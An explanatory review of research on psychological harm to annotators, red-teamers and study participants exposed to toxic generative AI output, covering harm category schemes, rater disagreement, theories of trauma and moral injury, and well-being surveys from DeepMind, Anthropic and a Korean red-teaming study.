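# Exposure to Toxic Content from Generative AI: Psychological Harm, Consent and Safeguards

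## What counts as harmful output, and who is exposed to it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video, some of which is hateful, violent, sexual or about self-harm. Companies and universities pay people to label this material. They also recruit people to provoke systems into producing it, so that developers can find faults before the public does, and they run studies in which participants chat with a system that may produce it unprompted. Researchers study how such material affects these people, what they should know beforehand, and which safeguards reduce the harm. Much of the evidence comes from the older job of moderating what people post on social media, and it may only partly apply to AI output.

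*Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) opens with a scenario of how exposure can happen, which combines risks that journalists and researchers have documented. A crowdworker, someone who takes short paid jobs online, accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations", expecting to label the emotional tone of online chats. Instead, the worker sees messages that people sent to a suicide crisis hotline, some with graphic references to self-harm. The worker finishes the job, but later tells the task designer, who wrote and posted it, that the messages set off symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and kept them awake for days. They say they would never have started if they had been warned. Humans wrote the messages in this scenario, and it involves AI because the task designer wanted data for a model that would support people's mental health.

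The requests for help in that scenario weren't abusive, but they still hurt the person who read them. So it matters whether "harmful" describes a text or its effect on a reader, and most definitions in use describe the text. Harmful output is text, images, audio or video from an AI system, in a category that the system's makers or researchers studying it consider likely to hurt someone. Toxicity is a narrower term for how rude, hateful or abusive people judge a text to be. It is usually measured as a score given by human raters or by a classifier, a program trained to imitate them. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), for instance, had raters score statements from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic) and counted anything above 3 as toxic. Polite instructions for injuring oneself might score low on such a scale but would still be harmful output. Exposure means that a person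 saw, read or heard the material, whether or not it affected them.

### Four categories and their borders

Most lists of harmful output center on hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. Microsoft uses these four categories in the content filter of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and grades content in each as safe, low, medium or high.

- Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as a race, a religion or a gender. The reason for the insult decides the matter. OpenAI, which offers other developers a service for checking text and images, classes hateful content about chess players as harassment, since chess players are not a protected group.
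- Violence covers physical acts meant to injure or kill, along with weapons and threats.
- Self-harm covers suicide and deliberate injury to oneself. Eating disorders usually belong here too.
- Sexual content varies most from one list to the next. Microsoft starts from any language about sexual anatomy or romantic relationships and then grades it, while OpenAI counts only content that is meant to arouse or that promotes sexual services, and exempts sex education.

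Whether content counts as harmful depends partly on context, as when a chatbot quotes a slur in a history lesson. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules of a widely backed safety test for chatbots. The rules permit otherwise hateful content in educational and documentary settings, and advise that the victims be shown respectfully. Microsoft treats general historical discussion as safe but grades a slur inside a direct quotation as low severity. It grades a historical reference to the Holocaust, without any endorsement, as medium severity under violence, and Holocaust denial as medium severity under hate. Giving both the same grade would be absurd as a moral judgement, but it is easier to defend as a guess about which texts might disturb a reader, because an honest account of mass killing can be very hard to read.

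Self-harm standards draw a similar line between talking to someone in crisis and encouraging them to hurt themselves. Under the AILuminate rules, a reply may describe suicide or give information about it, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. OpenAI puts a speaker's stated intention to self-harm in a separate category from content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it. Microsoft rates a person's plea for help as low, and incitement to self-harm as medium or high. By these standards, many of the hotline messages in the opening scenario would be rated low or fall outside the scale.

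A text can also fall into more than one category. Microsoft gives the example of a passage that its classifier marks as both sexual and violent.

### How the category schemes differ

MLCommons, an industry association that runs benchmarks, built AILuminate so that buyers and regulators could compare chatbots. The benchmark covers 12 hazards. The five physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass harm. The five nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy violations and intellectual property violations. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral), are contextual, meaning a company may leave them out of the test where they pose no problem for its product.

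AILuminate classifies each reply as violating the rules or not, without grading its severity. Annotators tend to mark ambiguous replies as benign, and they flag borderline ones for further review if they cannot decide. MLCommons grades whole chatbots from Poor to Excellent based on how many of their replies violate the rules. Poor means more than three times as many violating replies as a reference system, and Excellent means fewer than 0.1% violating replies. In the overall count, a reply that encourages suicide counts the same as one that gives legal advice without a disclaimer. Each test also consists of a single prompt and reply, so it cannot detect anything that builds up over a long conversation. Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop the list to assess the risk of actual harm.

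OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, which are mostly subdivisions of the core four plus harassment and illicit advice. For each category, it returns a score between 0 and 1. The score is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in the category, though it is easy to misread as a measure of severity. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, which means that the picture very probably contains violence but indicates little about how gruesome it is. The service accounts for severity only through a few subcategories, such as "graphic" violence or "threatening" hate. Only six of the 13 categories work on images, hate is not among them, and the service does not classify audio at all.

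The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a much broader list for organisations that manage risk. The generative AI profile in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) names 12 risks, including false information, environmental damage and weak computer security. Two concern content that might distress a viewer: "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" and "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content". NIST defines risk by how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but it offers no scale for grading a single output. Unlike the other lists, the profile mentions that people in distress react badly when a chatbot's reply is merely unhelpful, and none of the content categories described so far would cover such a reply.

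In an invented example, a user asks what happens in the third chapter of a novel, and the chatbot answers: "Anna learns that her brother has taken his own life. She blames herself, and a friend persuades her to ring a helpline."

- Under AILuminate the reply is acceptable. It describes a suicide and does nothing to enable, encourage or endorse one.
- Under the categories of OpenAI it is arguably self-harm content, since that category includes content that "depicts" such acts. Whether the classifier would flag it is uncertain. OpenAI warns that even a safety-aware reply can trigger a flag, and advises developers against blocking automatically on the scores.
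- Microsoft would grade it low, the level for fictional characters who plan or commit suicide.
- In the profile from NIST it fits nowhere comfortably. The nearest entry concerns recommendations to carry out self-harm, and the summary recommends nothing of the sort.

A researcher could not learn from any of these results whether to show the summary to someone who lost a brother last year. Only one of the four schemes, Microsoft's, grades individual texts, and even it does so partly by the attitude they express. It gives a low grade to violent or graphic scenes in fiction so long as they do not glorify the violence, and reserves the high grade largely for propaganda, endorsement and explicit detail. A vivid murder in a short story may therefore get a lower grade than a dull extremist pamphlet, even though an annotator might well remember the murder for longer.

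### Harm to the viewer and harm to other people

The schemes sort content this way because they protect several kinds of people at once. Instructions for a chemical weapon endanger the people someone might use it on, though reading them may not harm the reader. Defamation injures the person it is about. So do nonconsensual intimate images, NIST's term for sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their agreement. The spread of such pictures can lead to declining mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts in the people depicted, who can suffer even if they never see the pictures.

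Studies of exposure try to measure harm to the viewer, which is separate from harm to the person depicted. An annotator who labels a fake pornographic image has usually never met the person in it, but still risks distress, unwanted memories or lost sleep. The two harms need different remedies, because deleting the image protects the person depicted but does not help an annotator who has already seen it. People who read hateful output about their own group are exposed to both harms, so it matters who does the rating.

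### Why raters disagree about severity

The largest comparison across countries concerns social media posts by people, not AI output. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 internet users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each respondent saw short descriptions of 33 of the survey's 66 types of content. For each type, respondents said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The severity score was the average of the two amounts, after adjustment for currency and for each respondent's own range.

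In every country, severity rose exponentially from the mildest type of content to the worst. A type's severity is roughly *y* = *Ae^kx^*, where *x* is its rank counted from the mildest, *A* sets the starting level and *k* is the growth rate. The growth rate ranged from 0.015 in India, where severity doubled about every 46 places, to 0.031 in Vietnam, where it doubled about every 22. American respondents rated child exploitation imagery almost 15 times as severe as clickbait.

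Respondents also rated how upsetting each type would be on a five-point scale. American ratings for the same two types differed by a factor of only 1.88. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the scale's ceiling hides the real distance. That is plausible, but the questions also measure different things, since a fine reflects what the poster deserves rather than how the reader feels. Only the upset ratings bear directly on exposure, so the factor of 15 is not a measure of distress.

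The countries agreed about the extremes of the severity ranking but not about the middle, where much of the material in AI studies falls. The rank of self-injury depictions differed by 45 places out of 66 between the countries that ranked them most and least severe. The gap was 43 places for sexually explicit language and 39 for images of mutilated people. Americans ranked violence as a whole far higher than Filipinos did (a median place of 23 against 46), and Egyptians were the strictest about sexual content. Each type of content drew only about 100 ratings per country, and respondents imagined the posts instead of seeing them, so the exact ranks deserve little weight. The general pattern is still a reason for caution in any study that recruits participants in one country and has a team in another decide which content is mild.

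Besides culture, a prompt's wording and a rater's expertise can affect harm ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), an analysis of the human ratings that developers use to train and test models, reports that prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording drew harm ratings as much as 100 points apart. Raters seemed to react to conspicuous words. Those without expert training may also lack the knowledge to judge whether, for example, a technical passage about a nuclear reactor is dangerous. These were ratings of prompts, but there is no obvious reason why ratings of replies would be different.

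A rater's own background may also affect what they judge harmful. Someone who has heard a stereotype all their life may recognise it in a phrase that an outsider finds bland. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tested this at Google DeepMind with conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. Annotators from that group judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases, and annotators from outside it in 30%. Only 17% of the conversations had annotators of both kinds, so some of the gap could come from differences between the conversations each set of annotators rated.

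Suvarna and colleagues took machine-generated statements about eight groups, added invented conversation around some of them, and collected three ratings of each item from members of the group discussed and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of items. Outsiders called the content toxic more often overall, especially when it was about Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women. The pattern reversed for content about Asian people, where outsiders missed harm that members saw. Agreement was modest, with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group.

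The two studies may not conflict. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic *to the target group*, so outsiders had to guess at other people's reactions, and in the United States a cautious outsider may guess high. The DeepMind annotators read whole conversations in which someone had deliberately steered a chatbot towards their group, and insiders may be better at recognising the harm in such conversations. So members of a targeted group can rate a text as more harmful than others do, but they don't always. These ratings also don't record how anyone felt, and a person's score for a slur may not match how much it upset them.

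### Who is exposed

Annotators read or view material that someone else has selected, and label it. The raters Suvarna and colleagues recruited gave about 49 ratings each on average, mostly of short posts. At DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues had 286 annotators judge 8,360 conversations and explain their ratings in writing. Two annotators judged each conversation, so each person judged nearly 60 on average. Much of this material was probably harmless, but annotators cannot know in advance which items will be harmful, so they cannot avoid them.

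Workers can mostly choose only whether to accept a task, and a vague title can make that choice meaningless. Leaving halfway may also count against them. Qian and colleagues point out that platforms score workers on quality and that those scores govern access to later tasks and pay, while workers have few ways to rate task designers. The DeepMind study had more generous terms, with pay by time at a local living wage, built-in rest and a way to opt out.

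Red-teamers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, so they help to produce the content they then have to read, which is a distinct psychological burden. They have more moment-to-moment control than annotators do. In the DeepMind study, 225 red-teamers held about 37 conversations each, averaging 16 turns. They chose the topic and when to stop, but the instructions specified which rule to get the system to break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to attack, sometimes the red-teamer's own.

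Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) focused on that overlap in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 people who had experienced prejudice in South Korea as students or graduates of universities outside Seoul, and asked them to prompt a chatbot to produce stereotypes about such people. Sessions lasted 120 to 150 minutes. The recruitment notice disclosed that offensive content was likely, and the researchers turned away seven applicants who already showed signs of traumatic stress. Few crowdworkers get this much screening and warning, so results from a group like this one may understate the effects on people who start a task without either.

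Participants who chat with a model in a study, perhaps about their health or politics, are not looking for harmful output and may never see any. If they do, it will be a reply to something they wrote, possibly something personal, whereas the text in a labelling task is addressed to somebody else. The researcher chooses the model and the length of the session. Participants who have given informed consent may stop at any time, but it is hard to consent meaningfully to a reply that nobody has seen yet.

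Ordinary users have the most control over their exposure but the least protection. They choose the product, the subject and when to use it, and they can stop at any time. Nobody screens them beforehand or checks on them afterwards, and their use can go on for months. They also encounter different content from testers. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations by topic and compared their own red-teaming data with real conversations that users had flagged because the system behaved badly. They counted about 26% of the red-teaming conversations in the clusters for racism and demographic hate, against about 4% of the flagged ones. Users more often complained about advice, computer code and refusals. The figures don't measure how often users are hurt, because the red-teamers had been told to seek out hate and a flag is not a measure of distress. They do suggest that a typical user's bad experience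 with a chatbot has little in common with what red-teamers encounter in their work.

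## Why exposure might cause psychological harm: the theory

Researchers have proposed five mechanisms by which exposure to a chatbot's violent or hateful replies might cause lasting harm. It isn't obvious why it would, because no person wrote the replies and the events they describe may never have happened. Some of the mechanisms concern what people read, and others concern what they do or how their employer treats them. Most of the supporting evidence comes from soldiers, police staff, slaughterhouse workers and other people whose work has little to do with AI.

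### Reading about suffering and hate

Secondary trauma means trauma symptoms that come from witnessing or reading about the suffering of others. One typical symptom is intrusion, in which an unwanted memory comes to mind unprompted. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* notes that police officers and social workers have long shown trauma symptoms, along with depression and anxiety. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, includes repeated exposure at work in its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), four Microsoft researchers, report in their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that content moderators have relied on that criterion in suing their employers.

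This theory fits annotators who label real messages to a crisis hotline well. If a model invented the messages, no real person suffered what they describe, so the theory applies only if readers react to the description itself.

Emotional contagion, the transfer of a mood from one person to another, can happen through text alone. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, experimented on 689,003 Facebook users. Seeing a friend express an emotion shifted a user's own, even without direct contact, facial expressions or tone of voice. A sample that large can reveal a tiny effect, so the result is better evidence that contagion through text exists than that it matters much to any one reader. The journal, PNAS, later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* because of questions about whether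 the users had given informed consent and could opt out.

A chatbot's tone may also affect the user's mood. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the chatbot's tone and the user's tone each helped predict how happy the user was afterwards. But the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, so these conversations are weak evidence about the effects of abusive replies.

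What people type may also affect them. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), some participants blamed ChatGPT for poor work and others encouraged it to feel proud. Both groups then wrote an email to a subordinate who had overlooked a testing step. Those who had blamed the chatbot expressed more negative emotion in their emails (an average score of 2.21, compared with 1.38). Some of that gap may exist because praising the chatbot made people kinder, and a single email is not enough to establish lasting change.

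Stereotype threat is the pressure people feel when they are aware of a negative stereotype about their own group. It affects only members of that group, and it can lower their mood and performance. Kim and colleagues give the example of women who do worse on a mathematics test after being reminded of the stereotype that women are bad at the subject. They argue that chatbots can trigger the same process. Their red-teamers grew more distressed during the task, though there was no comparison group. Even a polite or accurate stereotype can have this effect, so a toxicity score could easily miss it. Still, psychologists use the theory mainly to explain poor performance, and short-term distress is much less serious than an illness.

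### Guilt, betrayal and working conditions

Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. *Moral Injury in Elite Sport* traces the term to the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who used it in 1994 to describe guilt, shame and anger in Vietnam veterans that did not fit the diagnosis of PTSD, a disorder centred on fear. Shay's definition stressed betrayal by someone in authority. In 2009 Brett Litz and colleagues extended the idea to a person's own acts and to acts they witness or learn about.

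Feeling betrayed by their institution may harm people who work with toxic content more than the content does. Conway, Redmond and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting the Protectors*, surveyed 661 British police officers and staff who investigate child sexual abuse material. Rates of depression and anxiety were well above normal, but the rate of PTSD was not. People who felt betrayed by their institution had worse mental health, and those who felt successful and supported had much better mental health. Exposure to the material was also associated with worse mental health, but much more weakly. A single survey can't show what causes what, since depression may make people feel unsupported.

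These results fit the job demands–resources model, a common explanation of burnout. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort at a physical or psychological cost. *The Role of Job Demands–Resources (JDR) between Service Workers' Emotional Labor* quotes a definition of resources as things that help people reach their goals, reduce the demands or let them grow. In the model, high demands lead to exhaustion, while resources keep people engaged. For an annotator, the demands would include the harmful items and the pace of work, and a supervisor who takes distress seriously would be a resource. Red-teamers often lack that kind of support. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports that the red-teamers interviewed consistently said their organisations did not acknowledge the psychological toll. If the model is right, the same content could exhaust one team and leave another fairly well,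 and it would hardly matter whether a human or a machine wrote it.

### The case that red-teaming is worse than reading

In an essay that draws on earlier research and reports no new data, Gillespie and colleagues say they think much of what is known about content moderators also applies to red-teamers. Both groups repeatedly see distressing material, often as contractors, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from talking about it. But red-teamers also have to take on the persona of, say, a harasser or a trafficker, invent a plan that such a person might try, and judge the result. Gillespie and colleagues quote one as saying, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They suggest that people who can't separate themselves from the role may come to feel guilty, or undergo a "loss of self" like that sometimes seen in undercover police.

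Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, turned this difference into an argument. They call the work "interactional labor", meaning a repeated cycle in which a person plays a malicious user, anticipates the harm, documents the output and starts again. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Red-teamers actively help to produce harmful content by playing a malicious role.
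2. Taking an active part in harm is linked to worse mental health than witnessing it.
3. People show real stress when they hurt a character they know to be unreal.
4. So red-teaming can damage mental health in ways that reading the same material would not.
5. Employers have a duty to protect workers from the hazards of their job, so they owe red-teamers mental health protection.

Few people would dispute the description of the work, but the two psychological premises are more doubtful because the evidence for them comes from activities very different from red-teaming. For example, Pendse and colleagues cite actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms in daily life, as evidence that playing a role can affect people afterwards. The employer's duty doesn't depend on these premises, because red-teamers would need protection even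 if their work were no more harmful than reading toxic content.

### Is doing harm worse than seeing it?

Pendse and colleagues rely first on studies of American veterans. Those who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD, even after researchers adjusted for how much violence they had seen. That adjustment can be crude. *Disarming Ex-Combatants' Minds* describes a study of 2,797 soldiers back from Iraq that measured combat exposure only by asking whether they had been wounded, had seen dead bodies and had watched anyone being killed. The soldiers who killed may have had more symptoms because they were in heavier fighting, which these three questions could not fully measure.

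*Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* examined how the harm might arise in 310 veterans. Perpetration statistically accounted for the link between combat and a combined measure of PTSD and depression. But the path from perpetration through guilt or shame, which moral injury theory predicts, was not significant.

Slaughterhouse workers are the other main comparison. Slade and Alleyne (2021), in *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, reviewed 14 studies and found more depression and anxiety among these workers than in most comparison groups. In one study of women in American poultry plants, 48% had symptoms of depression, compared with 20% of other working women. Workers who dealt directly with animals or carcasses tended to have the worst mental health.

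This is hard to attribute to killing. A Turkish study found slaughterhouse workers no more depressed than butchers, who cut up animals that someone else has killed. In a small Australian sample, workers who handled carcasses scored higher for aggression than those on the kill floor, the opposite of what we would expect if killing caused the harm. The jobs are also badly paid and dangerous, and people who already have mental health problems may take them because they have few other choices. Slade and Alleyne conclude that the studies cannot show causation.

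*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) supports Pendse and colleagues' premise better than they do, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the premise applies to typing. In the experiment, some participants carried out pretend attacks, such as hitting a fake leg with a hammer or firing a disabled gun at an experimenter's face. Others watched someone else do it, and a third group did harmless things like slicing pretend bread. The researchers measured how much participants' blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress. In the minute before each action, this measure rose by an average of 75 units for those about to attack, 34 for those about to watch and 29 for the harmless group. Yet attackers and watchers reported similar increases in bad mood.

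Cushman and colleagues think the body reacts to how an action looks and feels, whatever its consequences. They suggest that signing a torture order or pressing the button that drops a bomb may not set off this reaction. Typing a prompt is much more like signing an order than swinging a hammer.

Red-teamers might still feel guilt, since guilt depends on what people believe about their actions. But unlike a soldier's killing of someone, which can't be undone, a red-teamer's prompt need not injure anybody and may help to protect the public. A red-teamer who keeps that in mind has less to feel guilty about, though they may still be disturbed by what they were able to think up.

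### Does it help to know that nobody is real?

The main evidence that people can feel stress in response to unreal characters comes from *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006). In the 1960s Milgram had found that many people would follow instructions to give a stranger what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks. Slater and colleagues rebuilt the experiment in virtual reality. Participants read word tests to a computer-animated woman and pressed a button to shock her after each wrong answer, up to 20 times. They all knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

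Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman, who protested more and more until she slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. Six of them stopped early, and 12 in all said they had wanted to. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 by the end. When she didn't answer the second-to-last question, they waited a median of 23 seconds before marking her wrong, although no real person would be shocked. Slater and colleagues suggest that participants knew explicitly that no one was suffering, but what they saw and heard gave them an implicit sense that someone was.

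The other 11 participants are a closer match for people who work with a text chatbot, because after a brief introduction they no longer saw or heard the woman and got her answers as text. All 11 gave every shock, and only one had wanted to stop. Their skin conductance, which tracks arousal through sweat, changed around the shocks, and their heart rate rose at the start of the task but had mostly settled by the end. They reported no significant increase in sensations such as trembling or sweating. Pendse and colleagues say this group also showed significant stress, though less of it. That seems too strong, because a loud buzz accompanied each shock and could itself have changed skin conductance. But the woman never protested in the text version, so the study didn't test whether written pleas, which a chatbot can make very convincing, would have upset people.

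Even the stronger reactions were brief, as Slater and colleagues had intended. A frightening film can also raise the pulse, but few viewers become ill.

Knowing that a machine wrote the text could soften its effect, because no one intends to carry out a chatbot's threat and an invented victim doesn't need help. But it may not help someone who reads a familiar insult about their own group, because they know that real people believe it. It might even make things worse for red-teamers. A moderator can blame whoever posted a vile message, but a red-teamer asked for the text and may feel that there is no one else to blame. The simplest test would be to show people the same text labelled as written by a human or by a machine, but none of the experiments described here did this.

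### Predictions that data can check

If exposure causes the harm, people who see more harmful output should develop more symptoms, as surveys of content moderators suggest. Comparing workers at a single moment is a weak test of this, because those who suffer most may quit, making long exposure look safer than it is, and some may have been unwell before they started. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of content moderators that recommends extending their protections to red-teamers, could not rule out earlier differences because it had no measurements from before the job began. A better study would measure people beforehand and again weeks later, and record how much support they had, since the police survey suggests that support may matter more than the amount of exposure.

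If Pendse and colleagues are right, eliciting harmful output should also be worse than reading it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to red-team a chatbot and others to read the resulting transcripts. Comparing red-teamers with moderators wouldn't settle the question, because moderators often see photographs and films of real violence. Red-teamers might instead be harmed less than readers, if their greater control over the conversation protects them.

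If stereotype threat contributes to the harm, members of a targeted group should suffer more than outsiders who read the same text. The difference should appear mainly for content about their own group, and that content should affect both their mood and how they think others see the group. Researchers could test this by showing every participant material about their own group and about another, and asking how each made them feel.

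## What participants in AI studies report about their own well-being

The most direct evidence on exposure comes from studies that showed people AI output and asked how it affected them. In 2021 and 2022, AI developers surveyed the well-being of people who rated or provoked harmful text for them. In one study, 62% of annotators said the work affected them worse than similar tasks did, while in another, participants gave that answer in only 2% of completed surveys. A smaller study from 2026 measured people's mood and self-esteem before and after they red-teamed a chatbot.

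### Three early surveys

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested ways to make a DeepMind language model less toxic. Contractors on Google's internal labelling platform read prompts and the model's continuations, then rated how toxic the continuations were. The researchers ensured that a classifier had scored at most 30% of the texts as highly toxic. Annotators received about an hour of training, including a module on well-being, and were paid for their time rather than per item. They could alternate with harmless tasks, decide how long to spend rating toxicity, or opt out.

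Annotators took a short survey after the first 100 ratings and then about every 2 hours and 45 minutes. It asked how much the task harmed their well-being compared with similar tasks without negative language, and the options were "much more", "a bit more", "the same" and "less". Most people answered several times, and Welbl and colleagues counted only each person's most negative answer. Of these answers, 30.2% were "much more", 32.1% "a bit more", 26.4% "the same" and 11.3% "less". The sample may have been quite small, since as few as 53 people could produce these percentages.

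Most annotators found the toxic task worse than ordinary labelling at least once. We can't tell how bad they felt, because the survey asked them only to compare the two tasks. Someone hardly affected by ordinary labelling could truthfully answer "much more" even if the toxic task was only slightly unpleasant.

A year later, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, asked nearly the same question while training Sparrow, a DeepMind research chatbot. They recruited UK residents with university degrees through a crowdsourcing platform. In the probing task, a form of red-teaming, participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as the one against threats. In the rating task, they read a finished conversation and judged whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Participants could skip any task or rule without penalty,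 and the researchers limited how much data they collected on sensitive topics.

Few people reported a worse effect than in similar tasks without harmful language. Such reports came from 12 of 533 surveys in the probing task (2.3%) and 13 of 209 raters in the rating task (6.2%). If eliciting harmful text is worse than reading it, as Pendse and colleagues argue, the probing task should have had the higher rate. But many probing conversations may have contained nothing harmful. In two pilots of that task, with 20 and 100 raters, all but 14 people said they hadn't seen any harmful language.

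One participant in the probing task wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and added that they didn't believe those things. This resembles a very mild form of the guilt that the theory of moral injury predicts. Glaese and colleagues then changed the instructions to say they understood that conversations might not reflect a participant's beliefs. In the rating task, two people skipped a sexual conversation because it made them uncomfortable, and another found a conversation about suicide sensitive. Skipping gave participants only partial protection, because they had to read a conversation before deciding whether to rate it.

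*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger project at Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, in which 324 American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to behave badly. A smaller group then reviewed a sample of 1,000 transcripts. Anthropic considered reviewing potentially riskier than red-teaming because reviewers read harmful conversations they had no part in writing. It asked the reviewers how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), and received 49 responses from a pool of 15 people.

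| Feeling | Average rating (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Alert | 1.02 |
| Determined | 0.98 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Nervous | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |
| Hostile | 0.16 |

The unpleasant feelings scored low, but none of the other feelings reached the midpoint of the scale, and being attentive or alert isn't the same as being happy. Averages can also hide a bad reaction. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses totals about 15 points, which could come from 15 ratings of slightly upset or about four of very upset.

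Ganguli and colleagues also say that the red-teamers enjoyed their task and had no significant negative emotions. That may be true, but the scores come only from reviewers, so they aren't evidence about the 324 red-teamers.

### How Anthropic tried to protect its workers

Before the project began, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had dealt with the safety of workers exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. They adopted these measures:

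- The instructions explained the task, the reason for it and the kinds of content to expect.
- Red-teamers chose their own topics, and Anthropic encouraged them to stay within what they could personally tolerate.
- Anthropic recommended breaks, walks, a cup of tea with a friend, mindfulness, a limit on time spent and switching to less harmful tasks in between.
- Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour, with no quota to meet.
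- Only a small group of workers from Upwork, a freelancing platform, did the reviewing. They shared a chat channel with one another and with research staff.
- Reviewers saw a preview of each transcript and could skip it.
- Reviewers received an optional well-being survey, at first after every 100 conversations and later less regularly.

Anthropic recruited 307 of the 324 red-teamers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, rather than by the hour. Workers could earn at least the Californian minimum wage at that rate, but paying per set rewarded speed and gave them a financial reason to skip the recommended walk. Exposure was also very uneven, with about 50 people making roughly 80% of the attempts. A survey of all the red-teamers could have found low average distress even if those 50 were doing badly.

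### Why the early figures differ

The gap between the two DeepMind studies surprised Glaese and colleagues. They suggested that mixing harmful topics with harmless ones and letting people skip may have helped, but they did not test this. Mixing probably mattered, because some of Sparrow's rules covered harmless topics, such as not repeating itself, and the untrained version of the chatbot rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it. Welbl and colleagues, by contrast, added texts with high toxicity scores because their detoxified models produced too few to compare.

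The freedom to skip is a less convincing explanation, because annotators in the earlier study could opt out too, though Sparrow's raters could also avoid a single rule or conversation and continue with the rest. That might help someone with one painful subject, such as a recent suicide in the family, but would do less for someone worn down by insults in general.

The Sparrow survey also let people answer that they thought they hadn't seen any harmful language. Those people still counted towards the total, so the 2.3% is not the rate among people who saw something harmful. The earlier survey had no such option, so everyone had to say how the toxic material compared with other work.

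When people answer repeatedly, counting each person's worst answer gives a much higher rate of harm than counting every survey. Suppose an annotator has a 10% chance of a bad session and fills in seven surveys. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. The method of Welbl and colleagues would count about half of such annotators as harmed, while the method used for Sparrow's probing task would count 10% of the surveys as negative. The first method is better for estimating how many people had at least one bad session, and the second for estimating how often sessions go badly.

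Anthropic's scores differ again, in that they record how people felt without comparing the work to other work. The results may be compatible, because most annotators could find toxic material worse than ordinary labelling and still feel only slightly upset by it. All three surveys share a weakness. AI developers were questioning people they paid, and workers who hoped for more tasks had some reason to sound content.

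### Red-teamers and stereotypes about themselves

Kim and colleagues' study was much more thorough: their 20 Korean red-teamers completed psychological questionnaires before and after the task. Many Koreans use the derogatory name *jibangdae* for universities outside Seoul. Students and graduates of these universities are stereotyped as generally less capable, which can affect their chances of being hired or even of finding a spouse.

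The researchers chose the 20 from 117 people who expressed interest. Applicants described times when the stereotype had upset them and completed the Korean version of the Impact of Event Scale-Revised, a questionnaire about trauma symptoms. The researchers excluded seven people who reported hyperarousal, which they defined as including disturbed sleep, emotional numbness and constant watchfulness, and gave them information about counselling.

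Participants first had a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red-teaming. They answered the questionnaires, spent up to 45 minutes red-teaming a chatbot, and answered the questionnaires again. Most used ChatGPT. Participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful. They then had a break with an optional guided meditation, an interview, and a debriefing. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress, and participants could stop at any time and still receive the full $38.

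The table shows how the scores changed. The *p* value is the probability of a change at least this large if the true average change were zero. Cohen's *d* is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people. The table leaves out minus signs because the second column gives the direction.

| Measure | Change | *t* | *p* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current distress (0–100) | Rose | 4.81 | < .001 | 1.08 |
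| Negative emotions | Rose | 4.45 | < .001 | 0.996 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.38 | .708 | |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 3.17 | .005 | 0.708 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | 1.21 | .241 | |
| Collective self-esteem (regard for one's group) | Fell | 2.10 | .049 | 0.470 |
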